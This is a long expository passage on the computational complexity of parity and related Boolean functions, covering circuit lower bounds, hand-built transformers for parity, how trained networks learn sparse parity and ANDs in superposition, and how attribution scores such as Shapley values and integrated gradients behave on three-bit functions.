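Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that parity is not in AC⁰, meaning that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed depth need more than polynomially many gates to compute it. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a proof that a computer can check step by step. For a fixed depth d, the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as exp(c · n^(1/(d−1))), where c is a positive constant that depends on d. At depth 2 this bound is exponential in n, as is the size of the network with one unit per odd pattern.

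The result for parity also implies that majority is not in AC⁰. Adding inputs fixed at 0 or 1 turns a majority gate into a test of whether S is at least k, for any chosen k. S is odd exactly when, for some odd k, it is at least k but less than k + 1. So if majority had small AND/OR circuits of constant depth, parity would have them too.

Parity needs far fewer gates when they are threshold gates. The network of Rumelhart and colleagues uses n + 1 of them at depth 2, which puts parity in TC⁰. How far this number could fall depends partly on how sensitive a single gate can be. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs. It equals the sum of the bits' influences. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses a 2014 theorem by Kane, which limits the average sensitivity of a threshold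 neuron to at most √n times a factor that grows no faster than a power of log n. For 101 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of about 8, while parity has 101, the largest possible value.

This gives a lower bound for a network with one hidden layer of threshold units. Flipping any input bit must change the output, so it must change at least one hidden unit. The average sensitivities of the hidden units must therefore add up to at least n. If each is at most about √n, the network needs at least about √n hidden units, apart from logarithmic factors. This leaves a gap between the lower bound and the known construction, which uses n units.

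A circuit can compute parity on all but a few inputs with a number of gates proportional to √n. *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2018) describes such a circuit at depth 2. It works because S is usually close to n/2. With 10,000 bits, S is between 4,800 and 5,200 on more than 99.99% of inputs, so 400 counting units with thresholds from 4,801 to 5,200 give the right answer on all of these. Testing the circuit on random inputs would probably not reveal its errors on the others.

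The known bounds are closer together for connections, which circuit theorists call wires. According to *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017), Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1+exp(−d)) wires to compute parity. Beame, Brisson and Ladner, and later Paturi and Saks, had already built parity circuits with n^(1+exp(−d)) wires. Here exp(−d) stands for a quantity that shrinks exponentially with depth, and its constants may differ between the two results. Extra layers bring the exponent closer to 1, but at any fixed depth the number of wires still grows faster than n. The tree and the folding network don't contradict this, since their depth grows with n.

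The lower bound ultimately rests on the XOR proof. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) states the lemma that connects them. Suppose that a threshold circuit with n inputs has δn wires. Then one can fix some of the inputs so that at least a constant multiple of n/δ² stay free and every gate in the first layer depends on at most one free input. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

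1. A gate that depends on at most one input can only copy it, negate it or output a constant. The next layer can do this work itself, so one can delete the first layer.
2. Fixing some inputs of a parity function leaves the parity of the others, or its negation. The shallower circuit still has to compute one of these.
3. Repeating this reduces the circuit to a single threshold gate. If two or more inputs are still free, this gate computes XOR or its negation, which is impossible.

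At depth 2, one round reaches the contradiction unless n/δ² is below some constant. So δ must be at least a constant multiple of √n, and the number of wires at least a constant multiple of n^(3/2). Depth 3 requires two rounds, and the second starts with fewer inputs but possibly just as many wires, so the bound is weaker, about n^(9/8).

### How attention weakens the effect of one bit

Parity is hard for a transformer because every bit matters, however long the input is. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved limits for both hard and soft attention. Under hard attention, one can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, regardless of input length. On a long enough input, flipping a remaining bit outside that set changes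 the parity but not the transformer's output.

Soft attention computes its weights with softmax. If all the attention scores over n positions lie between −A and A, no position can have a weight greater than e^(2A)/(n − 1), which is about 0.007 when A = 1 and n = 1,001. Changing one symbol can have a large effect at its own position, but it changes the average that a head computes at other positions only by an amount proportional to 1/n. Later layers can multiply this change by a constant, but because the number of layers is fixed, the effect on the final output still shrinks as 1/n.

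Flipping one bit changes a string's parity, but if the string is long, it barely changes the model's output. Hahn concluded that the model's cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises low confidence in the right answer, therefore approaches the level of guessing as strings get longer. The model can still be accurate, because one that gives odd strings a 0.5001 probability of being odd and even strings 0.4999 would classify them all correctly. Hahn also noted that, for any maximum length, some transformer can be both accurate and confident up to that length, but the number of heads and layers or the size of the parameters has to grow with that maximum.

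### Transformers that compute parity

Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy at all input lengths. It has two layers with two heads each. Its encoding of position i includes i/n, where n is the input length including an extra token at position 0, and a number that is +1 when i is even and −1 when i is odd. The transformer gives its answer at the extra token.

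1. In the first layer, one head averages uniformly over all positions and stores S/n and 1/n at each of them.
2. At each position i, three ReLU units compute ReLU(S − i − 1) − 2ReLU(S − i) + ReLU(S − i + 1), divided by n. The result is 1/n at position S and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other gives more weight to even ones. Subtracting their results gives a positive number if the marked position is odd and a negative number if it is even.

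The transformer uses S to select a position in the string. The position information already includes whether each position is odd, so the transformer doesn't have to calculate this from S as the feed-forward networks do. For example, the string 1101101 has five 1s, so the transformer marks position 5, which is odd.

When n is even, the final number has size 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how unevenly the second-layer heads weight odd and even positions. With c = 1, the model assigns the seven-bit string a probability of about 0.506 of being odd. At n = 1,000, the probability for an odd string is only about 0.5000004. Increasing c hardly helps, because tanh(c) never exceeds 1.

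Layer normalisation can remove this weakness by rescaling the final number to a fixed size. Chiang and Cholak proved that it can bring the cross-entropy as close to 0 as desired, but only if the small constant that software adds to avoid division by zero is set to 0. With any positive constant, Hahn's limit applies again. Training also may not find weights that achieve this, and Chiang and Cholak's attempts to train a transformer on parity failed.

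Their position information contains i/n, so it has to change with the input length n. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this dependence by adding a third layer. A head can compute any function f(n) with a plain average if position i contributes i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1). In the sum of these contributions, everything cancels except n·f(n), and dividing by n leaves f(n).

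The first layer uses this trick to compute ln n. The second layer then gives each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of α/n, where α is a small constant such as 1/100. The weighted average of the bits is

γ = 1/(1 + α/S − α/n)

This number is easier than S/n to compare with a position i. Comparing S/n would require i/n, which mixes the position with the length, while comparing γ requires α/i and α/n, which the transformer can obtain separately and subtract. The third layer gives each position a score that is highest at i = S, and multiplies the scores by a large number so that nearly all the attention goes to that position. It then reads whether that position is odd or even. An input with no 1s needs a separate check because this design has no position 0.

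This version still requires every position to attend to the whole input, whereas most language models use causal masking, which limits each position to itself and earlier positions. Kozachinskiy and Steifer also set no limit on how fast the numbers in the position information grow. In 2025, Yang and colleagues described a two-layer transformer that works with causal masking and needs no position information beyond a start token, but it relies on hard attention and on layer normalisation without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero.

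Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoid all of these requirements with four layers. Their transformer uses softmax attention and no layer normalisation, works with or without causal masking, and has position information that grows only polynomially. Its look-up works only if S is at most a small fixed fraction of n, so the first layer splits the input into M interleaved strings, for a fixed even number M. It also adds a 1 to each string so that none is all zeros, which leaves the overall parity unchanged because M is even. M heads find the parities of the strings in parallel, and the last layer combines them with one ReLU unit for each even pattern of results. This last step uses the same construction as the large pattern network described earlier, but its size depends on M and not on n.

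### Why one layer is not enough

All these transformers have at least two layers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot compute parity at every length, which had been an open question. Each number a head outputs is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both weighted sums of the bits plus a constant. The rest of the network has a fixed size, so its answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree in the bits. By Kane's theorem, the transformer's average sensitivity is therefore at most about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas parity's average sensitivity is n. One layer is enough for majority, whose average sensitivity grows as √n.

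One layer is also enough for parity if the number of heads can grow with the input. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, found that a transformer with k heads, a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1.

This model adds k fractions, one from each head, and outputs 1 if the sum is negative. The proof that k heads cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits has three steps.

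1. Multiply the sum by all k denominators. They are positive, so the sign stays the same. The result is a sum of products with k factors each, and each factor depends on at most one bit. Every product therefore ignores at least one of the k + 1 bits.
2. Add up the result over all inputs, counting inputs with even S as positive and those with odd S as negative. Each product cancels out, because flipping a bit that it ignores reverses the sign but leaves the value unchanged. The total is 0.
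3. If the transformer computed parity, the result would be negative whenever S is odd and at least 0 whenever S is even. The total from the previous step would then be greater than 0, which is a contradiction.

The same cancellation proves Minsky and Papert's theorem when their terms replace the products. The cancellation holds for any embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) and any numerical precision, so increasing either cannot make up for a missing head.

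To compute parity with k heads, Rajaraman and colleagues give head j the denominator S + j and a numerator linear in S, choosing the numerators so that the sum of the heads changes sign each time S increases by 1. For two bits, the heads can be (4S + 19)/(S + 1) and −35/(S + 2). Their sum is 1.5 at S = 0, about −0.17 at S = 1 and 0.25 at S = 2. The model outputs 0 when the sum is positive and 1 when it is negative, so its outputs are 0, 1 and 0.

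This kind of transformer needs far more heads for most Boolean functions than for parity. One layer with 2^n heads can compute any Boolean function of n bits, and Rajaraman and colleagues proved that almost all such functions need at least a constant multiple of 2^n/n² heads.

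## What networks trained on Boolean functions learn

The constructions so far have hand-chosen weights. Training instead starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. The standard procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. The loss depends only on the outputs, so a network can learn the right truth table with weights very different from those of a hand-built solution.

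### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity problem, the label is the parity of k of the n input bits. The network trains on random inputs and their labels, with no information about which k bits determine the label. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of these bits.

In principle, a few examples are enough to identify the right set. A wrong set predicts each label correctly half the time, so the chance that at least one wrong set fits all 24 random examples is at most about 0.1%. Gradient descent struggles because a nearly right set predicts the labels no better than a completely wrong one. If the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 matches the label only when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which happens on half of all inputs. The parity of bits 10, 11 and 12 also matches on half. A learner therefore can't use accuracy to find the right set one bit at a time.

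In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of 2 to 4 relevant bits in inputs of 10 to 30 bits. These included ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons and single neurons whose activation function was a zigzag or a sine wave. With a suitable step size, every kind reached 100% accuracy in at least a fifth of its runs. In almost all cases, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly.

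### Progress before the rise in accuracy

Barak and colleagues argue that SGD does not find the right set of input bits by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of their million runs on one task did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on the examples the network saw afterwards.

They found that the gradient does contain a very weak signal. A simple case shows where it comes from. The bits are coded as +1 and −1, so the label is the product of the relevant bits. One ReLU unit has all its weights at 1, and the loss falls as the product of output and label rises.

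1. The unit is on when more bits are +1 than −1, so the majority function determines whether it is on.
2. The update to weight i is proportional to the average of the label times xᵢ, with inputs that leave the unit off counting as 0.
3. If bit i is relevant, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits.
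4. When k is even, majority correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the relevant weights get a larger update.

With five bits, two of them relevant, the correlation is 3/8 for the relevant bits and −1/8 for the others. The first training step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three by a third as much. With 101 bits, the correlation for a relevant bit is about 0.08 if two bits are relevant, but only 0.0008 if four are. Distinguishing 0.0008 from sampling noise takes about 1.5 million examples. For n bits, k of them relevant, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1).

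A single ReLU unit cannot compute parity, but Barak and colleagues used this signal to prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn it. The proof needs an even k, specially chosen initial weights and batches of about n^k examples. In their experiments, networks also learned parity with odd k and with batches of a single example, which the proof doesn't cover.

A simpler network helps explain why accuracy rises so suddenly. It splits the inputs into k groups with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. On average, a relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other groups, while the irrelevant weights stay the same. With three groups, doubling the relevant weights makes them grow four times as fast. At first the irrelevant bits affect each sum much more than the relevant one does, so the output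 is barely better than a guess. Barak and colleagues proved that when k is at least 3 and n is large, this network's error is at least 49% for nearly all of training.

Changes in the weights show that a network is making progress even when its accuracy isn't improving. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any single weight since the start of training grew steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat.

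### A sparse subnetwork replaces a dense one

Most of these runs used new examples at every step. Networks trained on a small, fixed set of examples first fit those examples and only much later give correct answers on new ones. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) examined individual neurons during grokking in *A Tale of Two Circuits*.

Their inputs had 40 bits, three of them relevant, and the training set had 1,000 examples. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, and the sign of its output was the answer. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They trained the network five times with different random seeds and tested it on 100 other inputs.

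To find out which neurons mattered, the researchers removed them in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first. The active subnetwork is the smallest set of remaining neurons that gives the same answers as the full network on a chosen set of inputs. Early in training, this subnetwork was dense, meaning it included a large share of the neurons. When test accuracy jumped to 100%, its size fell by orders of magnitude, to between six and eight neurons.

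Merrill and colleagues traced these few neurons back through training. For most of training, their weights were about as large as those of other neurons. Just before the jump, they began to grow rapidly, while most of the others decayed towards zero. The small group, run alone, soon produced the same outputs as the full network, while the rest of the network became worse at reproducing them. They used a random group of the same size as a control.

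They describe this as competition between two largely separate subnetworks. The dense one fits the training data first, and once the training loss is almost zero, weight decay favours the solution that needs fewer large weights. They saw the same pattern with four relevant bits and with weaker weight decay. The timing supports their account, but they call the causal link only likely because they did not intervene on the growing neurons during training.

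The early solution may also involve more than memorised answers. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on addition. Before the jump, its test accuracy matched the share of test sums it had seen in reverse order in training, such as b + a for a + b.

### Six neurons or four

The final subnetworks in the five runs had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues compared these sizes with those of three hand-built networks that compute the parity of three bits. All three hand-built networks give a positive output for odd parity and a negative output for even parity.

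The eight-neuron network has one neuron for each pattern of the three bits. Neurons for odd-parity patterns have positive output weights, and the others have negative ones. The network needs neurons for the even-parity patterns because the output has no bias that could make it negative when no neuron fires.

The six-neuron network keeps the four neurons for odd patterns, each with an output weight of +10. It replaces the other four with two broader neurons, each with an output weight of −1. One fires on 001, 011 and 101, and the other fires on 000, 100 and 110. Each broader neuron therefore fires on one odd pattern, 001 or 100, but the +10 outweighs the −1 there.

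| Input | From the four pattern neurons | From the two broad neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 001 | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| 010 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 011 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 100 | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| 101 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 110 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 111 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The four-neuron network counts instead of matching patterns. In terms of S, the number of relevant bits that are 1, its output is

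1 − 2ReLU(1 − S) − 2ReLU(S − 1) + 4ReLU(S − 2)

which gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 as S goes from 0 to 3. One of the four neurons always outputs 1 and stands in for the missing bias. This is a version of the zigzag network for parity, and none of the five trained networks was that small.

Merrill and colleagues speculate that the trained networks match patterns, as the six- and eight-neuron constructions do. Their only evidence is the number of neurons. They do not report that the learned weights resemble either construction's, and a different six-neuron network could produce the same answers.

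Training can also succeed when the network has no spare neurons. Barak and colleagues trained ReLU networks with only k hidden neurons, the minimum for the parity of k bits, and these learned the task when the batches had at least 16 examples. Three bits have four odd patterns, so a network with three neurons can't use a separate neuron for each. The mechanism a network learns may therefore depend on how many spare neurons it starts with.

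### Why transformers have trouble with parity

Transformers learn sparse parity fairly well but have persistent difficulty with the parity of the whole input. Recurrent networks, which process the input one symbol at a time, learn full parity easily. Hand-built transformers can compute full parity, so the difficulty must lie in finding or keeping the right weights.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure a transformer's sharpness by adding a small random vector to its parameters and averaging the squared change in output over all inputs. A solution with high sharpness sits in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small parameter change in most directions makes the output wrong.

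Their main theorem links sharpness to average sensitivity, the measure behind the one-layer limit for parity. If the outputs are +1 and −1 and the inputs are long enough, even a tiny random change to the parameters changes the model's output. The average squared change is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide models. For parity, average sensitivity is n, so the bound is close to 1, the same error as a model that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority, average sensitivity grows only as √n, so the bound shrinks towards zero and predicts no such problem.

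A single bit has little effect on an average over a long input, so a transformer that computes parity needs either very large weights or a layer normalisation step that greatly magnifies small differences. Layer normalisation does this only when the activations are nearly equal. A small random change to the parameters usually makes them less equal, and the model then loses most of its sensitivity to single-bit changes.

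Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction on transformers trained at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten runs for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose abruptly when the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so these measurements describe only solutions that training found.

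The theory also explains why solutions for short inputs fail on longer ones. A model that is slightly off the exact solution may work at length 20, but its errors become severe on long enough inputs.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the problem. The model can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so that each step only requires the XOR of the previous answer and one new bit. With this change, Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness even at lengths of about 300.

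Their theorem applies to transformers without causal masking, in the limit of very long inputs. It describes the shape of the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes, so it makes it plausible that parity is hard to learn but doesn't prove that training must fail.

### Many ANDs in few neurons

The networks described so far each compute one function. Larger networks compute many at once and may have fewer neurons than functions. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case of this, in which a network with one hidden layer must compute the AND of every pair of its n inputs. A linear read-out then recovers each AND from the hidden neurons.

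The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of inputs is to give each pair its own neuron, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1). With 100 inputs, this takes 4,950 neurons. The network can use fewer if only a few inputs are active at once. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read off x₁ AND x₂, one averages the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

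Suppose that ten neurons are connected to both x₁ and x₂, and that one of the ten is also connected to x₇.

- If only x₁ and x₂ are active, all ten neurons output 1, so the average is 1.
- If only x₁ and x₇ are active, one neuron outputs 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0.
- If all three are active, nine neurons output 1 and one outputs 2, so the average is 1.1.

The errors come from neurons that the pair shares with other inputs, and averaging keeps the errors small. Each neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it takes part in several unrelated computations, so it is impossible to tell from one neuron alone which AND made it fire.

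For a fixed limit on the number of active inputs, the number of neurons needs to grow only as log⁸ n divided by the square of the permitted error. This is far slower than the growth in the number of pairs, but it saves neurons only when n is very large. For n = 100, log⁸ n is about 200,000, so there is no saving over one neuron per pair.

In a large network, the inputs to a layer may also share neurons, which researchers call superposition. For this case, the theorem by Hänni and colleagues requires about √n neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, although their abstract gives the larger figure of n^(2/3). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses √n.

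*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on this kind of sharing. It considers a network that can compute any list of M ANDs, given the right parameters. Different lists need different parameters, and there are so many lists that describing the parameters takes at least a constant multiple of M log M bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the weights form square matrices, the network needs at least about √(M log M) neurons. The paper's construction uses about √M · log M neurons, which is close to the minimum.

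The smaller network by Hänni and colleagues does not violate this limit. Its final step is a read-out with separate weights for every pair, whereas Adler and Shavit's limit applies to networks whose inputs and outputs also share neurons.

### What training finds for the AND task

A wide enough network with random weights represents the AND of every pair of inputs before any training, as Hänni and colleagues proved for normally distributed weights. The read-out for a given pair adds the outputs of neurons in which the two inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the other neurons. Reading an AND from a hidden layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there.

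*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks on the task to see which solution they would learn. The main experiments used 100 inputs, with exactly three active at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons. Most weights in the hand-built network are 0, but in the trained networks every neuron received a substantial weight from every input. Each neuron's weights clustered around two values, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest, arranged in no visible pattern.

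For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes. Class A has the higher weight on both inputs, B₁ only on x₁, B₂ only on x₂, and C on neither. Newgas shows how these combine to give AND, leaving out the effect of the other inputs and using a bias of 0.05:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B₁ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
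| Class B₂ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A − B₁ − B₂ + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The read-out computes AND by averaging within each class and combining the averages, so every neuron contributes to every output and no single class computes AND. With different read-out weights, the same neurons give XOR or any other function of the two inputs.

The networks kept this dense solution even when they had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair. Newgas offers two reasons. First, averaging over all the neurons cancels more noise than averaging over a few, at least when few inputs are active. This argument relies on approximations that Newgas does not prove. Second, weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, which favours spreading a computation out, since four weights of 1/4 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1. With ten or more active inputs, some networks,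 particularly those with few neurons, output about 0.4(xᵢ + xⱼ) instead of the AND.

### Feature channels

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports a more orderly form of sharing, called feature channel coding, in networks that learned a single formula. A channel is a group of neurons that all compute the same small function, such as the AND of x₃ and x₆. In an ideal example, x₃ and x₆ each have a weight of 1 on neurons 4 and 10 and 0 on all other neurons, and both neurons compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). Another channel may include neuron 4 or neuron 10, but if it doesn't include both, the next layer can distinguish the two channels.

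Adler and Shavit's theoretical construction used such channels but did not show whether training would produce them. To test this, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The target formula was an OR of eight ANDs, such as x₃ AND x₁₁, with each input in exactly one AND. The researchers used 30,000 random inputs with between two and six active variables.

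The raw weights showed no obvious pattern. The channels appeared after three steps that use mainly the signs of the weights:

1. Put the two inputs of each AND next to each other in the weight matrix.
2. Separate the neurons with positive output weights, which provide evidence for the answer 1, from those with negative output weights, which provide evidence against it.
3. For each AND, list the neurons in the positive group that have positive weights from both inputs. These neurons are its channel.

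The channel for the AND of x₃ and x₁₁ consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The channel for the AND of x₉ and x₁₃ consisted of neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, so the two shared neurons 0 and 6. Neuron 4 was polysemantic and belonged to the channels of four ANDs. As in the experiments by Newgas, the ANDs shared neurons even though the network had enough neurons for each AND to have its own.

Sharing causes false signals, which the negative group helps to cancel. If only x₃ and x₄ are active, the right answer is 0, because they belong to different ANDs. Their positive weights overlap on neurons 0 and 4, so some evidence for 1 reaches the output. Neuron 3, in the negative group, has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄ and pushes the output down. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so it interferes much less when that pair is active.

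The first of the three steps uses the formula that the network is supposed to have learned, which might make the pattern look clearer than it is. Adler and colleagues therefore also tried to recover formulas from the weights alone. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the other input whose weights were most similar. When the network had enough training data to generalise well, this method recovered almost every formula in full.

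The next experiments used harder formulas, with 32 inputs, four inputs in each AND and up to 64 ANDs. Errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden neurons. The number of positive weights explains why. With j hidden neurons, about j/2 are in the positive group, and each has about 16 positive weights, which makes 8j in total. A channel uses four of these weights on each of its neurons, so there is room for 2j channel neurons, counting a neuron once for each channel it belongs to. If there are as many ANDs as hidden neurons, each AND gets a channel of about two neurons. The trained networks came close to this limit, and errors rose once the average fell below about 1.5 to 2 neurons per channel.

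Channels also formed before the network could use them. In networks with 32 hidden neurons and four ANDs, the channels had formed after about two passes through the training data, when the error was still around 55%. The error fell only after the weights in the negative group had settled.

*Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a later version of the work at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes the results as complete mechanistic interpretations of several small networks. One of the 2025 experiments suggests that channels alone do not fully explain how a network computes its answer. Adler and colleagues trained networks to detect four consecutive 1s in a string of 128 bits, then tried to detect such runs using only the channels. The channels missed 7.7% of the strings that contained a run, while the networks missed 1.7%. The test left out the negative group, which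 may explain much of the gap.

Adler and colleagues also trained networks on formulas of the opposite form, an AND of eight ORs such as x₃ OR x₁₁. The hidden neurons detected pairs in which both inputs were 0, and any such pair pushed the output towards 0. This computes the same function, because the formula is false exactly when both inputs of some pair are 0. Adler and colleagues had expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs and the output neuron to combine them with AND. They knew the formula and still predicted the wrong mechanism, so knowing a trained network's function is not enough to know how the network computes it.

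## Scoring inputs: what attribution methods report for OR, majority and parity

Attribution methods for inputs differ mainly in which changes to the input they examine. Some change one input at a time, while others average over many combinations of changes or follow the output along a path from a baseline to the input. With three bits, one can compute each method's scores by hand and trace any disagreement to its cause.

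### Five scores

In these formulas, F is the network's function, x the input, x′ the baseline and n the number of inputs.

- Occlusion sets one input to its baseline value and records how far the output falls: aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ).
- The gradient score is the slope of the output at the input itself: aᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ at x.
- Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input: aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. The position α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.
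- The Shapley value averages an input's effect over all orders of adding the inputs. Let v(T) be the output when the inputs in the set T have their values from x and the others have their baseline values. Then aᵢ = Σ |T|!(n − |T| − 1)!/n! · (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)), where the sum covers every set T without i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in T come before i in a random order.
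- Influence, as before, is the chance that flipping a bit flips the output: Infᵢ = Pr[F(x) ≠ F(x with bit i flipped)].

Influence describes the whole function, so unlike the other four it needs no particular input or baseline.

### The input 111

The next table gives each input's score at 111, with 000 as the baseline. The two gradient rows are for the ReLU networks that compute their output from S: the one-unit network for OR, the two-unit network for majority and the zigzag for parity.

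| Score per input | OR | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Influence | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

When all three inputs are active, occluding one leaves two, which is enough for OR and majority to stay at 1, so every input scores 0. Parity falls to 0, so every input scores 1. The scores add up to 0 for OR and majority and to 3 for parity, although the output differs from its baseline value by 1 in each case. The networks in *AttributionLab* are designed to avoid this problem. They count coloured pixels, and adding any relevant pixel to the background or removing it changes the output by the same amount, so no relevant pixel is redundant in the way that the inputs to OR are.

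The gradient is 0 for OR and majority because both networks' outputs are flat around S = 3. The parity network's zigzag has a slope of 1 there. At 110, where S = 2, the zigzag bends and has no gradient, because its slope is −1 just below the bend and +1 just above it. Lee and colleagues include this problem in their unit tests as "shattered gradients", where a tiny change in the input barely alters the output but drastically alters the score.

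Integrated gradients gives nonzero scores despite the flat stretches because its path starts at the baseline. Along the path S = 3α, so the output of OR rises as α goes from 0 to 1/3, and the output of majority rises as α goes from 1/3 to 2/3. In both cases the slope with respect to each input is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so each input scores 1/3.

The Shapley value also gives 1/3 for all three functions, but the averages behind it are quite different. They depend on whether an input is added first, second or third:

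| Position in the order | OR | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each input is equally likely to be in each position, so its score is the average of the column. Averaging hides the fact that OR needs one input, that majority needs two, and that inputs to parity cancel each other, all of which can be seen in the column.

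Shapley values always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, and bits with interchangeable roles always get equal scores. Each bit must therefore score 1/3 for any symmetric Boolean function of three bits that is 0 at the baseline 000 and 1 at the input 111. OR, majority, parity and AND are the only four such functions.

Influence distinguishes the three functions, but it cannot explain the output on a particular input. In three-bit OR, each bit has influence 1/4, even though flipping any single bit changes the output at 000 and no single flip changes it at 111.

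### A score of zero for bits that matter

For two-bit parity at the input 11, with the baseline 00, the output is 0 with no inputs added, 1 with either one and 0 with both. Whichever input is added first raises the output by 1, and the second lowers it by 1. Averaged over the two orders, each input has a Shapley value of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Integrated gradients on the zigzag also gives 0, because the slope is +1 for half of the path and −1 for the other half.

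When both bits of two-bit parity are 1 and the baseline is all zeros, each bit has a Shapley value of 0, the same as if the function ignored both bits. Yet flipping either bit changes the output, and occlusion gives each a score of −1. The Shapley axioms guarantee a score of 0 for an input that has no effect in any combination, but an input that does have an effect can also score 0. This happens in parity whenever the number of active inputs is even, because the output is then the same as at the baseline and the active inputs split a total of 0 equally.

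The zeros also depend on how one represents an absent input. The popular software tool SHAP approximates a version of the Shapley value that has no single baseline, where v(T) is the average output over all inputs that agree with x on the set T. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses this version and treats all inputs as equally likely. For two-bit parity at 11, the average output is 1/2 when zero bits or one bit is fixed and 0 when both are, so each bit scores −1/4.

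At 111, this averaged version gives each input bit 1/24 for OR and 1/6 for both majority and parity. The OR scores are lowest because OR equals 1 on seven of the eight three-bit inputs, so only 1/8 is left to divide among the bits. Majority and parity both average 1/2 over random inputs. For majority, fixing the first and second bits at 1 raises the average by 1/4 each time, and fixing the third adds nothing. For parity, the average stays at 1/2 until the third bit is fixed, which adds 1/2. Averaged over the three positions in the order, the increase is again the same for both functions, at 1/6.

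### Integrated gradients on two parity networks

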